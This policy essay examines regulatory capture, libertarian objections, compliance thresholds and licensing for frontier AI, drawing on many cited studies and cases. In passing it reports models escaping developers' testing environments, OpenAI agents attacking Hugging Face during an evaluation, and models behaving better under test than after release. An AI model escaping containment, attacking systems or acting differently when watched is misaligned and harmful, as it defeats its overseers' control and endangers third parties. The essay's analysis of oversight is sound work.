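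Businesses cited sources less often than any other kind of organization. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses, and trade associations cited about 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research roughly eight times as often as businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses, which suggests that companies may leave legal arguments to the associations that represent them.

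Tran and colleagues also found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they relied on their own studies. They had expected businesses to do so more, as earlier research had found in the food industry. Just over half of the commenters they examined cited their own work, and 38 organizations accounted for 55 percent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

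The results give little support to the idea that companies overwhelm AI regulators through public comments, a tactic that only one expert mentioned in Wei and colleagues' interviews. But citations are an imperfect measure of technical detail. A developer can fill pages with claims about its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may find those claims harder to check than a journal article. A company with easy access to officials may also save its best arguments for a private meeting.

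The study also does not show whether the comments influenced the outcomes. Many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule. In other fields, some studies find that businesses influence final rules more than other commenters do. But Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules found that when an agency cited a comment, the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of cases.

### Safety as a reason for rules and against them

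In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety has "enormous potential" for capture. Metcalf notes that safety rules have broad support among researchers, politicians and the public, and warns that powerful organizations could use those rules to enrich themselves unjustly. Frontier AI meets all three conditions that Dickinson, drawing on Metcalf's paper, says make an industry prone to capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

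A company can also use safety to argue against a rule. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) build on legal scholar Tim Wu's account of file-sharing software, whose designers tried to make copyright law hard to enforce. Wu distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it, and Yew and Judge find both in AI. Encryption can help a company avoid legal costs, since the company cannot give investigators user messages it cannot read. Safety testing can help change the law if lawmakers accept a company's voluntary tests in place of binding requirements.

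These examples come from AI companies' own statements. In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that methods for evaluating AI risks were "nascent" and that officials should concentrate on developing them. In 2024, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, discussing a California bill on the largest models, SB 1047, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". When the EU was drafting its AI Act, Google recommended technologies that protect privacy by limiting access to data, and noted that these would make it hard to give regulators the direct access the draft required.

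All three statements may be correct. A regulator that requires a test nobody knows how to run will get paperwork rather than a meaningful result, and inspectors can't see data that engineers have hidden from everyone. Yew and Judge argue that a sound argument can still serve the company that makes it, without claiming that the technologies fail to protect people or that the companies are insincere. They conclude that lawmakers should ask what the company would accept instead. Anthropic has since given its own answer in a bill it drafted in 2026. The bill relies on outside evaluators, which is hard to reconcile with a wish to postpone regulation indefinitely, although it would also override some state laws.

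### Two opposite accusations

Critics accuse the leading companies of seeking rules that their rivals cannot afford to follow, and also of weakening or blocking rules. The first accusation became common after Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. Critics have since cited other evidence, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for California's audit laws and OpenAI's campaign for a federal framework. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

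The companies reply that the rules they support would spare small firms. Altman told the senators that a licensing system should not slow down startups, researchers or open-source projects. Amodei replied to Sacks that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the California transparency law the company had endorsed exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Such an exemption answers the concern about startups, but it does less for a challenger just above the threshold, which must build a compliance department that the leaders already have. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that large companies might have the motive Sunstein describes, which is to force their own practices on competitors.

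The second accusation has more specific evidence. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold above which stricter duties apply. In California, much of the industry fought SB 1047, which AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes as a narrow bill with basic documentation and review requirements. OpenAI, which had asked for licensing the year before, warned that the bill could slow progress and said that Congress should set the rules. That position is consistent with OpenAI's later federal blueprint, but as long as Congress passes nothing, a company that opposes state rules in favor of federal ones has no rules to follow.

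Dean Ball, a critic of centralized regulation, also doubts that new barriers are the main danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules without needing to seek new ones.

Both accusations can be true of the same company, and even of the same rule. *AI Hype and the Capture of EU AI Regulation*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, criticizes an EU proposal to relax limits on using sensitive data for AI. It predicts that the largest companies would treat the change as permission to process this data on a huge scale, while small firms would struggle to document the "appropriate" safeguards. If so, a looser rule would also favor the largest companies. The accusers have interests too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate warnings about capture, including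 those from Andreessen Horowitz, which funds opponents of regulation.

### Testing one case: Mistral and the EU AI Act

Carpenter and Moss's three-part test can be applied to the case of the French developer Mistral. Cédric O, formerly France's minister for digital affairs, was known as a critic of the technology industry. According to press reports that Wei and colleagues cite, he then joined Mistral at its founding as an adviser and shareholder, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from regulatory requirements. Two of their interviewees raised the case independently.

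An account of the public interest can start from the Act's stated purpose, which is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights. But both sides can appeal to that purpose. Opponents of an exemption can cite protection, and Mistral can argue that Europeans will adopt AI more readily if a European company can afford to build it. Settling the matter would require evidence of how much risk an exemption would have added and how much it would have helped Mistral compete.

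Whether policy moved toward the industry depends on which draft the final AI Act is compared with. The Act is stricter than the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would have imposed duties on all developers of such models, including open-source ones. The Act is looser than that version because it exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties unless their models pose a systemic risk. Mistral benefits from this exemption for the models it releases openly, but the Act still applies to the company.

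Mistral campaigned openly, so its intent is the easiest part to establish. But the public record is not enough to show that the campaign secured the concession. The French government wanted a national AI champion for its own reasons, Germany and Italy joined it in November 2023 in opposing binding rules for these models, and American companies were lobbying in the same direction. Any of them might have secured the same concession without Mistral. Comparing notes from Cédric O's meetings with French officials against France's negotiating positions before and after those meetings would provide much better evidence than anything public so far.

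## Libertarian objections and the unintended effects of rules

The dispute over Mistral concerned the wording of a rule, but libertarian critics question whether governments should write such rules at all. They expect even well-meant oversight to fail, expand, or serve someone other than the public. Industry capture is only one of their reasons, and most of the others would still apply if AI companies never lobbied.

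### What officials cannot know

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. A shipper knows which freighters will sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses will soon be vacant. Much of this knowledge is local and quickly goes out of date, so a central planner cannot collect it. Prices convey some of it instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people use less of it without having to know why.

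Several free-market groups now apply this argument to AI. Depp's *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, dismisses the quarrel over whether Washington or the states should regulate AI, arguing that neither has the knowledge, incentives or capacity to do it well. According to a summary by the Committee for Justice, Depp thinks better data cannot remove the uncertainty, because uncertainty is part of innovation. The R Street Institute argues that developers and users understand each application better than an agency could. It therefore wants rules to come from competing private bodies, which would lose customers if their assurances proved worthless.

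The knowledge problem is strongest against rules on how people may use AI, because nobody can foresee all the uses. It is a weaker objection to a duty to disclose test results, since disclosure gives officials knowledge they lack. Hayek's mechanism also depends on prices, and nobody pays a price for making an epidemic more likely. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek himself accepted restrictions on poisonous substances and noted that prices cannot deal with factory smoke. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Artificial Regulation* similarly argues that regulation "can and does solve market failures", but that officials cannot be sure in advance that a given rule will work.

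Governments also know some things that companies do not. Adam Thierer (2025), a technology analyst at R Street, told a House subcommittee that federal officials have classified intelligence that may bear on AI safety. He was arguing against regulation by states, which lack this intelligence, but developers generally lack it too.

### Innovation without prior permission

Thierer is best known for arguing that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default. In his Mercatus Center book *Permissionless Innovation*, he puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict an invention. The opposite approach, the precautionary principle, holds an invention back until its developers can show that it will do no harm.

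Thierer defines permissionless innovation, in the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), as a default with an exception: governments may step in early if someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society. Much of the disagreement over frontier AI is about whether anyone has made that case.

Free-market writers' views of AI risk have differed over time. In January 2025, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) described the fear of an AI apocalypse as "highly speculative". By August 2026, models had escaped their developers' testing environments, and the libertarian Cato Institute had published *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*. In it, Frazier (2026) calls the cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks "very much real" and thinks existing institutions are poorly equipped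 to evaluate them. He would let private bodies do the testing but leave coercive decisions to the government.

Thierer's own testimony fits the exception better than the default. He praised America's "try-first" philosophy and asked Congress to preempt state rules on frontier models. But he also proposed federal safety oversight of those models by the National Institute of Standards and Technology and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more authority and money if necessary.

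Earlier scares are a reason to ask for good evidence. *AI Regulation* recounts that commentators in 2010 feared bioterrorists would use synthetic biology to engineer viruses, including one aimed at the president's DNA. Those attacks did not happen. This is weak evidence about the danger of a different technology, but it shows how easily people can mistake a frightening scenario for a forecast.

The case for a permissive default rests on opportunity cost, the value of what people give up. In the Cato study *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, Levine (2025) divides the cost of a rule into two parts. In the short run, people pay to administer the rule and lose some output. In the long run, they lose products that nobody develops. Legislators may overlook the long-run loss because it is hard to see.

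The effect of regulation on technology companies is hard to measure. Levine points to Europe, where he thinks precautionary rules have held them back. The seven largest American technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and in 2023 American startups attracted 165 percent more venture capital than European ones. But Europe also differs in its capital markets, languages and labor laws, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of regulation.

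Levine expects capture in AI to work mainly through audits and impact assessments, or through laws that shield particular workers from automation. As requirements grow more complex, large developers benefit from having legal teams, and existing compliance firms gain business. He makes this prediction in a short passage, without data on audits, but he does draw attention to auditors, whom the usual account of capture leaves out. They profit from complicated audits, so they may lobby for them even when developers do not.

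### Powers that outlast the emergency

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs described a ratchet in the growth of government. During a war or a depression, the public demands action and the government takes on new powers. When the crisis ends, the government shrinks, but not to its former size, because some of the laws remain and people have grown used to them. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control dealings with wartime enemies. In 1933, with the country at peace, President Roosevelt invoked it to close the nation's banks.

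In 2026, the White House gave critics a new example, which Londoño (2026) describes for Cato in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*. The June executive order set up voluntary evaluations and disclaimed any intention to license models. When Anthropic then widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the ban too complex to enforce and shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with tighter safeguards, after private talks.

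Londoño calls this a "licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse than an open one. An agency acting under a statute would have to publish its reasons, hear appeals and answer to Congress. In this case, he writes, the government relied on verbal evidence, and the public learned about it from the press. Another private company had warned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Nothing in his account suggests that the warning was false or that the company acted for commercial reasons. But where officials publish no standard and negotiate in private, a company could use a safety complaint to hurt a competitor, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

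The episode fits the start of Higgs's pattern, in which officials stretch an existing power to meet a new fear. It is not yet clear whether they will keep using it after the fear subsides. Londoño wants Congress to define by law which risks justify intervention and what the executive may do about them. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), he recommends a light-touch law that could survive a presidential veto. Without a law, officials in a crisis will use whatever powers they already have, so Higgs's argument supports writing narrow powers with an expiry date before a crisis at least as well as it supports having no law.

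### The state as a dangerous user

Governments also want to use dual-use technology themselves. In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of its models and allow their use for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic, which held a defense contract worth up to $200 million, refused. The Pentagon then decided to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it ordinarily applies to foreign adversaries, according to *The Knowledge Problem and AI Governance* (2026), an essay on the dispute.

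The dispute supports a libertarian worry that Stigler's theory does not cover. An agency with the power to order safeguards could also order a developer to weaken them for the benefit of the army or the police. Making the agency more independent of developers would not reduce this risk, and might increase it if the agency became closer to the rest of the government.

But the Pentagon did not need an AI regulator to pressure Anthropic. It used its procurement powers, which it would have had under even the most permissive AI policy. It is also not obvious that a private company should decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Legislators can reduce the danger by keeping the safety agency separate from the agencies that use the models and by barring it from ordering the removal of safeguards.

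### How unrelated groups could use a regulator of models

Dean Ball has warned about pressure from groups outside the AI industry. He made the argument in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, in his own newsletter, while California was considering SB 1047. His example runs as follows:

1. A state creates an agency to prevent catastrophes caused by frontier models. Few dangerous models appear, so the staff have little to do and want to prove their worth.
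2. Parents start teaching their children at home with AI, and public schools lose pupils and jobs.
3. Teachers' unions complain to legislators, who control the agency's budget. The agency has no authority over education, but the tutoring services run on the same general-purpose models that it regulates.
4. The agency looks again at a developer's safety paperwork, decides that the assurances are not "reasonable" after all, and demands internal records or goes to court.
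5. Legislators reward the agency with more staff and wider powers.

Ball invites readers to replace the teachers with doctors, lawyers or any other well-connected group. He adds that the version of SB 1047 then under discussion let the agency change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further for a particular purpose. He saw nothing to stop the agency from lowering the threshold for education or legal services and so bringing a whole field under its control.

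This is not regulatory capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense, because the group that redirects the rule is not the regulated industry, but the public could lose just as much. In Ball's example, developers would be on the public's side, so separating them from the agency would remove one of the few organized opponents of the teachers' unions.

The example is hypothetical, and each step depends on a feature that a legislature could change. The agency needs a vague standard to reinterpret, a budget that legislators can threaten, and a threshold that it can move. A statute that listed specific catastrophic harms and gave the agency no authority over other uses would make the fourth step much harder. It would do less to prevent the fifth, since a later legislature can amend the law.

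One of Ball's readers replied in a comment that if a scandal breaks when no agency exists, legislators will write a new law in a panic, and it will probably be broader. A modest law passed early might prevent a worse one. However, the reader shared Ball's fear of drift and pointed out that people had used California's environmental law to sue over noise from college students.

Ball has since moved somewhat toward supporting regulation. The Dossier's *The Federal AI Moat*, a hostile newsletter article, quotes a *New York Times* essay in which he and Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, ask Congress to require independent audits of developers' safety claims. The article treats this as regulatory capture in Anthropic's interest. Kristian Stout takes a narrower position in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026), a commentary on another of Ball's posts. Stout accepts that AI is risky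 and asks where the risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses it there.

### Harm to people who never agreed to the risk

The main reply to the libertarian case is that people may take risks with their own lives and property but not with other people's, a principle most libertarians accept. Someone who buys an unreliable chatbot has agreed to put up with its mistakes, but a patient in a hospital that loses power after an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to that risk and may never have heard of the developer.

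Courts can often deal with such harm afterward by ordering compensation, the approach many libertarians prefer, but this works only if the company can pay. Suppose a developer has assets of $20 billion, and its model has a 1 percent chance of causing $200 billion in damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $200 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Thierer advises dealing with problems as they arise, which requires that someone can still fix them at that point.

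Some harms are irreversible. Money does not bring back the dead, and a developer cannot recall a model after others have copied it. This favors early action, because waiting permanently gives up choices. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that the case for keeping society's options open is overwhelmingly strong for anyone who considers transformative AI possible.

Critics can reply that rules are hard to reverse too. Suppose a temporary restriction costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a feared harm of $1 trillion, and that after one year everyone will know whether the harm was real. If Congress would repeal the restriction once it proved unnecessary, it is worth having whenever the chance of the harm is above 1 percent. If Higgs is right and the restriction stays for 30 years, it costs $300 billion in total, ignoring interest, and the chance has to be above 30 percent.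 An expiry date that Congress respects can therefore justify a precaution at a much lower level of risk.

The argument from harm to third parties justifies rules to prevent epidemics, attacks on infrastructure and models escaping control, but legislators also propose rules it does not justify, such as those that protect adults from disappointing products or occupations from competition.

### Two precedents: encryption and pathogens

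Even a justified control may fail. American governments have tried to control other dual-use technologies, with very different results.

In the early 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies needed a license to export it, and they could usually sell abroad only products with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used about 250 workstations to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

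Strong encryption spread despite the export rules. Phil Zimmermann released his free program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so Zimmermann and his supporters published the code on paper, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and civil liberties groups went to court. In January 2000, the government let companies export mass-market products with keys of any length after a single review.

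In 2015, 15 years after the United States repealed its limits on the strength of exported encryption, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade encryption and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. The rule was meant to keep foreigners' communications readable, but it had left Americans' communications exposed. The software industry had lobbied hard for the repeal and profited from it, but the public also gained secure online banking and shopping.

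Controls on dangerous pathogens have lasted. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris ordered plague bacteria by mail from a supplier in Maryland, and the next year Congress told health officials to regulate transfers of what the law calls select agents. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the controls to possession. Laboratories that hold a listed organism or toxin must now register, submit to inspections and allow access only to people the FBI has checked.

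These controls made research more expensive. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on Select Agent Research* (Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, with research on a less restricted bacterium as a control. After 2002, each paper on anthrax or Ebola took two to five times as much funding. But more scientists entered the field, and contrary to expectations the work did not become concentrated in a few institutions. Generous public funding after 2001 probably explains part of both results, because a sudden increase in money can raise the number of researchers and the cost of each paper.

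Nobody can show how many attacks the controls prevented, because such attacks were already rare. The record also supports the libertarian warning about the state's own use of what it regulates. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax came from a scientist at an army laboratory. In 2015, the Pentagon admitted that another army facility had been sending out live anthrax for years while its staff believed it was dead.

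Physical form explains much of the difference between the two cases. A pathogen has to be grown and stored, and few people have a legitimate need for it. Anyone could copy encryption software at no cost, and millions of people needed it to protect themselves.

A frontier model can resemble either. While its developer keeps the weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned) on its own servers, few people hold them and inspectors know where to find them. Once someone publishes the weights, the model is like PGP. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model with open weights in July 2026. No American order can recall the copies. Controls on frontier models therefore have to act before release, and they are much less useful if a comparable model is freely available elsewhere.

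### Compliance as a fixed cost

Compliance burdens small companies most because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. Thierer quotes the saying that "paperwork favors the powerful". If a law required every developer to employ compliance staff, commission tests and file reports, at a cost of $10 million a year, a company with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 percent of it on compliance. A company with $50 million in revenue would spend 20 percent, which might be more than its profit.

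Delay, by contrast, costs companies in proportion to their sales. If a review stops all sales for a month, a large company and a small one each lose about a twelfth of their annual revenue, though the small one may suffer more because it probably has less cash. A rule that requires only reports therefore puts small firms at the greatest relative disadvantage, but it also gives the largest firms the least reason to fight over any single decision.

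Revenue can be a misleading measure of size in frontier AI, because a new developer may have few sales but billions of dollars from investors. If it spends $1 billion a year on research, a $10 million compliance bill adds 1 percent to that and is unlikely to keep it out of the market. The same bill could ruin a startup that adapts someone else's model for dentists. The fixed-cost objection is therefore weak against rules that apply only to the few companies training the largest models, but strong against rules that also cover everyone who builds on those models.

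### What Europe's data protection law did to small firms

The best-measured example of these effects is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. Levine states that the regulation hurt startups and helped established companies but gives no figures, though two groups of economists have produced some.

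*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracks 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It estimates that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave the store. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect.

The missing apps matter because nobody can tell in advance which ones people will like. If developers launch half as many, some of the missing apps would have become popular. Janssen and colleagues estimated a model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to enter the market, then compared the long-run market with and without the law. They found that the law reduced both total app use and consumers' benefit by about a third. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions as well as the data, and they leave out whatever people gained in privacy. The estimates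 of entry and exit rely on a comparison over time, so anything else that changed in the Play Store at the same time could distort them.

*Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), compares which companies supplied more than 27,000 popular websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. A week after enforcement began, the number of suppliers per website had fallen by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers, measured by adding up the squares of their market shares, rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase came from suppliers that handle personal data, and Google and Facebook gained relative to the rest.

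By the end of 2018, the overall changes in supplier use and concentration had disappeared, but an effect remained in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. A plausible explanation is that websites cut back on suppliers when they feared strict enforcement and relaxed when little enforcement followed. If so, the law's early effect on competition depended on how companies expected regulators to act as well as on its text.

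These results carry over only partly to AI. The data protection law applied to nearly every business with European users, including people who wrote apps in their spare time. A frontier safety law would apply to a few companies that already employ many lawyers, so it is unlikely to cause anything like the loss of a third of all developers. Laws on the use of AI are more similar to the data protection law. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from the developers, distributors and business users of AI systems that affect decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a firm posting a job advertisement on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees it.

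The finding on suppliers may carry over better because it concerns customers' choices. A hospital worried about its own liability may prefer a well-known developer with many audit reports to a newcomer whose model is just as safe. A rule could then lower the newcomer's sales even if it exempts the newcomer. A voluntary public certificate that small developers could obtain cheaply would reduce this disadvantage.

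### Choosing whom the rules cover

Legislators usually answer the fixed-cost objection with a threshold. California's 2025 transparency law applies its strictest duties only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Thresholds protect small firms but create a new problem at the boundary.

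Suppose the $10 million compliance cost begins at $500 million in revenue, and a company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. A company just below the line would need another $50 million in sales to cover that cost, so growing from $499 million to $540 million would reduce its profit. In France, where many labor rules begin at 50 employees, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms with just under 50, which suggests that firms respond to such incentives. A fast-growing AI company would probably pass through this revenue range in months, so the distortion should matter less for it, unless compliance costs far more than $10 million.

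Each measure of size fails in its own way:

| Threshold | Whom it protects | What it can miss | How a company might stay below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Developers of small models | Small models with dangerous abilities | Classify some of the computing as something other than training |
| Revenue | Startups with few sales | Well-funded laboratories that sell little | Delay sales or book them elsewhere |
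| Research spending | Startups and most businesses that only use AI | Cheap but dangerous models | Split spending among related companies |

Computing power has the most obvious link to the technology, and SB 1047 relied on it, but Ball and Ramakrishnan explain how quickly that link weakened. In September 2024, shortly before the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released a first version of o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, which the bill's sponsors tried to prevent by adding a minimum training cost of $100 million.

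Even counting the operations used to train a model is difficult. Developers often use one model to generate training data for another, and legislators have to decide whether that computing counts. The rules must also cover training runs that fail and restart, and models that keep learning after release. If a regulated model designs another that needs less computing, legislators must decide whether the new model is also regulated. Companies can lobby over each of these decisions and arrange their work to stay under the threshold. Inspectors may then spend their time auditing computing records, with no gain in safety.

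A threshold based on a model's dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for those abilities, since finding one could bring them under regulation. That would undermine a law whose main purpose, at this stage, is to discover what the models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating companies rather than individual models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They compare this to finance, where a bank's conduct can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, concentrate on products because a maker can rarely make a pill more dangerous after selling it. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser who now runs an institute for AI auditing, also wants auditors to assess organizations rather than single models (Rozenshtein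 and Brundage 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws*).

A law that regulates companies can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or let an employee sabotage its security systems. It might run a powerful model only inside the company, or combine two models that are harmless separately. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, the developer would report regularly on new abilities and the precautions it had taken. It would also report major decisions between those regular reports, so nobody would have to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one.

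Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. The first is that a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to keep each below $1 billion. They think courts could handle this as they already do with banks and employers, by treating companies under common control as one. It would also be easy to notice, since there are so few frontier developers. The second objection worries them more. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a law aimed at the biggest spenders will miss many of the people who can misuse those abilities. They admit they have no very good answer. Strict limits on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement, so they favor heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

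A spending threshold deals well with the fixed-cost objection because it exempts small companies. It does less to prevent capture and could make one part of that problem worse. Ball and Ramakrishnan count between five and ten American companies at the frontier, which is the kind of small group that Olson expected to organize easily. The regulator's staff would deal with the same few companies year after year, and those companies would be the most likely source of expertise and later jobs. Companies above the threshold also gain if it falls far enough to burden their challengers, while those just below it gain if it rises.

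## Licensing frontier models or their developers

After deciding which companies a law covers, legislators can ask them for reports or, through licensing, make them wait for permission. Licensing was popular in 2023. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Sam Altman both recommended it at a Senate hearing. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked for leading AI companies, listed licenses among the ways to enforce safety standards for frontier models. Congress enacted none of these ideas, but several federal proposals in 2026 included licensing again.

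### Models, developers and uses

A regulator can license a product, as with drugs; a company, as with banks; or a use, as when it permits a medical device only for detecting a particular disease. This choice determines how much a frontier developer can lose from one decision. If the regulator refuses a use, the developer loses one group of customers. If it refuses a model, the developer loses a generation of its main product. If it refuses to license the developer itself, the whole business closes.

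A narrow license is not always better. A license for use in hospitals would not stop an intruder from using the same model to break into a hospital's network, because the intruder would not apply for one. Doctors could also use the licensing process to lobby against competition from AI, much like the teachers' unions in Dean Ball's example. A model license would cover the model the intruder uses. A developer license has the advantages that Ball and Ramakrishnan see in regulating companies, such as avoiding disputes over updated models. But officials will hesitate to revoke it, since that would also end services that millions of customers rely on.

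### From application to withdrawal

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation, a demanding form of licensing. The regulator requires a company to test a product before releasing it and uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. Because the regulator can refuse, companies test more than they otherwise would and follow its methods more closely. Most of the cost comes from the tests.

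Applied to frontier models, such a system would have six steps, and a developer could influence all of them:

1. Application. The developer describes the model, its training, its safeguards and its release plans. It decides when to file and what to include, and an experienced company will have discussed both with officials beforehand.
2. Required tests. The agency specifies the tests, and the developer or an outside laboratory runs them. Companies can press for tests that their models already pass, or repeat a test and report the best result.
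3. Judgment. Officials compare the results with the legal standard. The vaguer the standard, the more the outcome depends on their outlook, their career plans and pressure from politicians.
4. Conditions. The agency may approve the model but limit its functions or customers, or ask for further studies. A company can accept strict conditions cheaply if it expects nobody to enforce them.
5. Monitoring. The developer reports incidents and inspectors visit. Officials who approved the model may not be eager to find out that they were wrong.
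6. Withdrawal. The agency suspends or revokes its approval. By then, customers depend on the model and will probably side with the developer.

Oversight can be weak after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments. This is evidence of poor enforcement but not of capture, because an understaffed agency would produce the same result.

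### Why an "FDA for AI" fits badly

Approval regulation works for medicines under conditions that took most of a century to develop. Carpenter and Ezell compare those conditions with the situation in frontier AI:

| What approval regulation needs | Medicines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear unit to approve | A molecule | A model that other people can retrain or connect to new tools |
| Identifiable companies | The sponsor that files the application | A few well-known developers, but many companies that adapt and deploy their models |
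| Tests that measure risk | Trials that estimate the chance of known harms, such as liver damage | Tests that may miss harms nobody has imagined |
| Tests that officials can observe | Registered trials involving hospitals and outside scientists | Mostly private tests with uneven documentation |
| Development that officials can detect | Products that are hard to sell in secret | Large training runs that data centers can notice, but smaller or foreign ones that may escape attention |

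Measuring risk is harder for a frontier model than for a drug. A drug trial gives the same molecule to many patients, so statisticians can estimate how often it causes harm. Nobody can observe a large sample of AI catastrophes, so testers deliberately attack a model to find its weaknesses, which is called red teaming. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than afterward.

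Officials can easily check the result of a cyber test, because the model either breaks into the target or does not. Nobody can ethically run an equivalent test of whether a model would help someone start an epidemic, so officials have to rely on indirect measures for that danger.

A license required only before release can also come too late to prevent harm. A drug that fails its trials is not sold, but thieves can copy an unreleased model, and the model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation, according to the testing organization METR. Carpenter and Ezell ask whether approval should start earlier, with large training runs or the operation of data centers. That would cover the period before release, but it would also give officials power over a company's research.

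Carpenter and Ezell consider two obstacles to licensing the most serious: enforcing the tests and restrictions, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not rule out licensing, but they recommend learning from lighter rules first, such as registration, reporting requirements and incident databases, while researchers improve and standardize the tests. American drug law developed in this way. The 1906 act let officials remove bad drugs only after they were on sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies had to prove effectiveness only from 1962. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the gradual approach has a weakness, because the first severe AI disaster may be hard to recover from.

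### How an honest regulator can favor established firms

*Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) showed mathematically that larger and older companies could get faster approvals from a licensing agency even if its officials took no favors and all the companies had equal political influence.

In his model, the agency wants to protect its reputation for safety. It treats approval as irreversible, because recalling a harmful product would not restore that reputation. But patients and companies want new products, so waiting also hurts the agency politically. Each trial gives the agency a noisy signal of how dangerous the product is, and the agency approves the product once the estimated danger is low enough that more data would not be worth the delay.

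The amount of data it needs depends on how much it knew at the start. Let *v* be its initial uncertainty about the product's danger, measured as a variance, and let *σ*² be the noise in one round of testing. After *t* rounds, the remaining uncertainty is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*v* + *t*/*σ*²)

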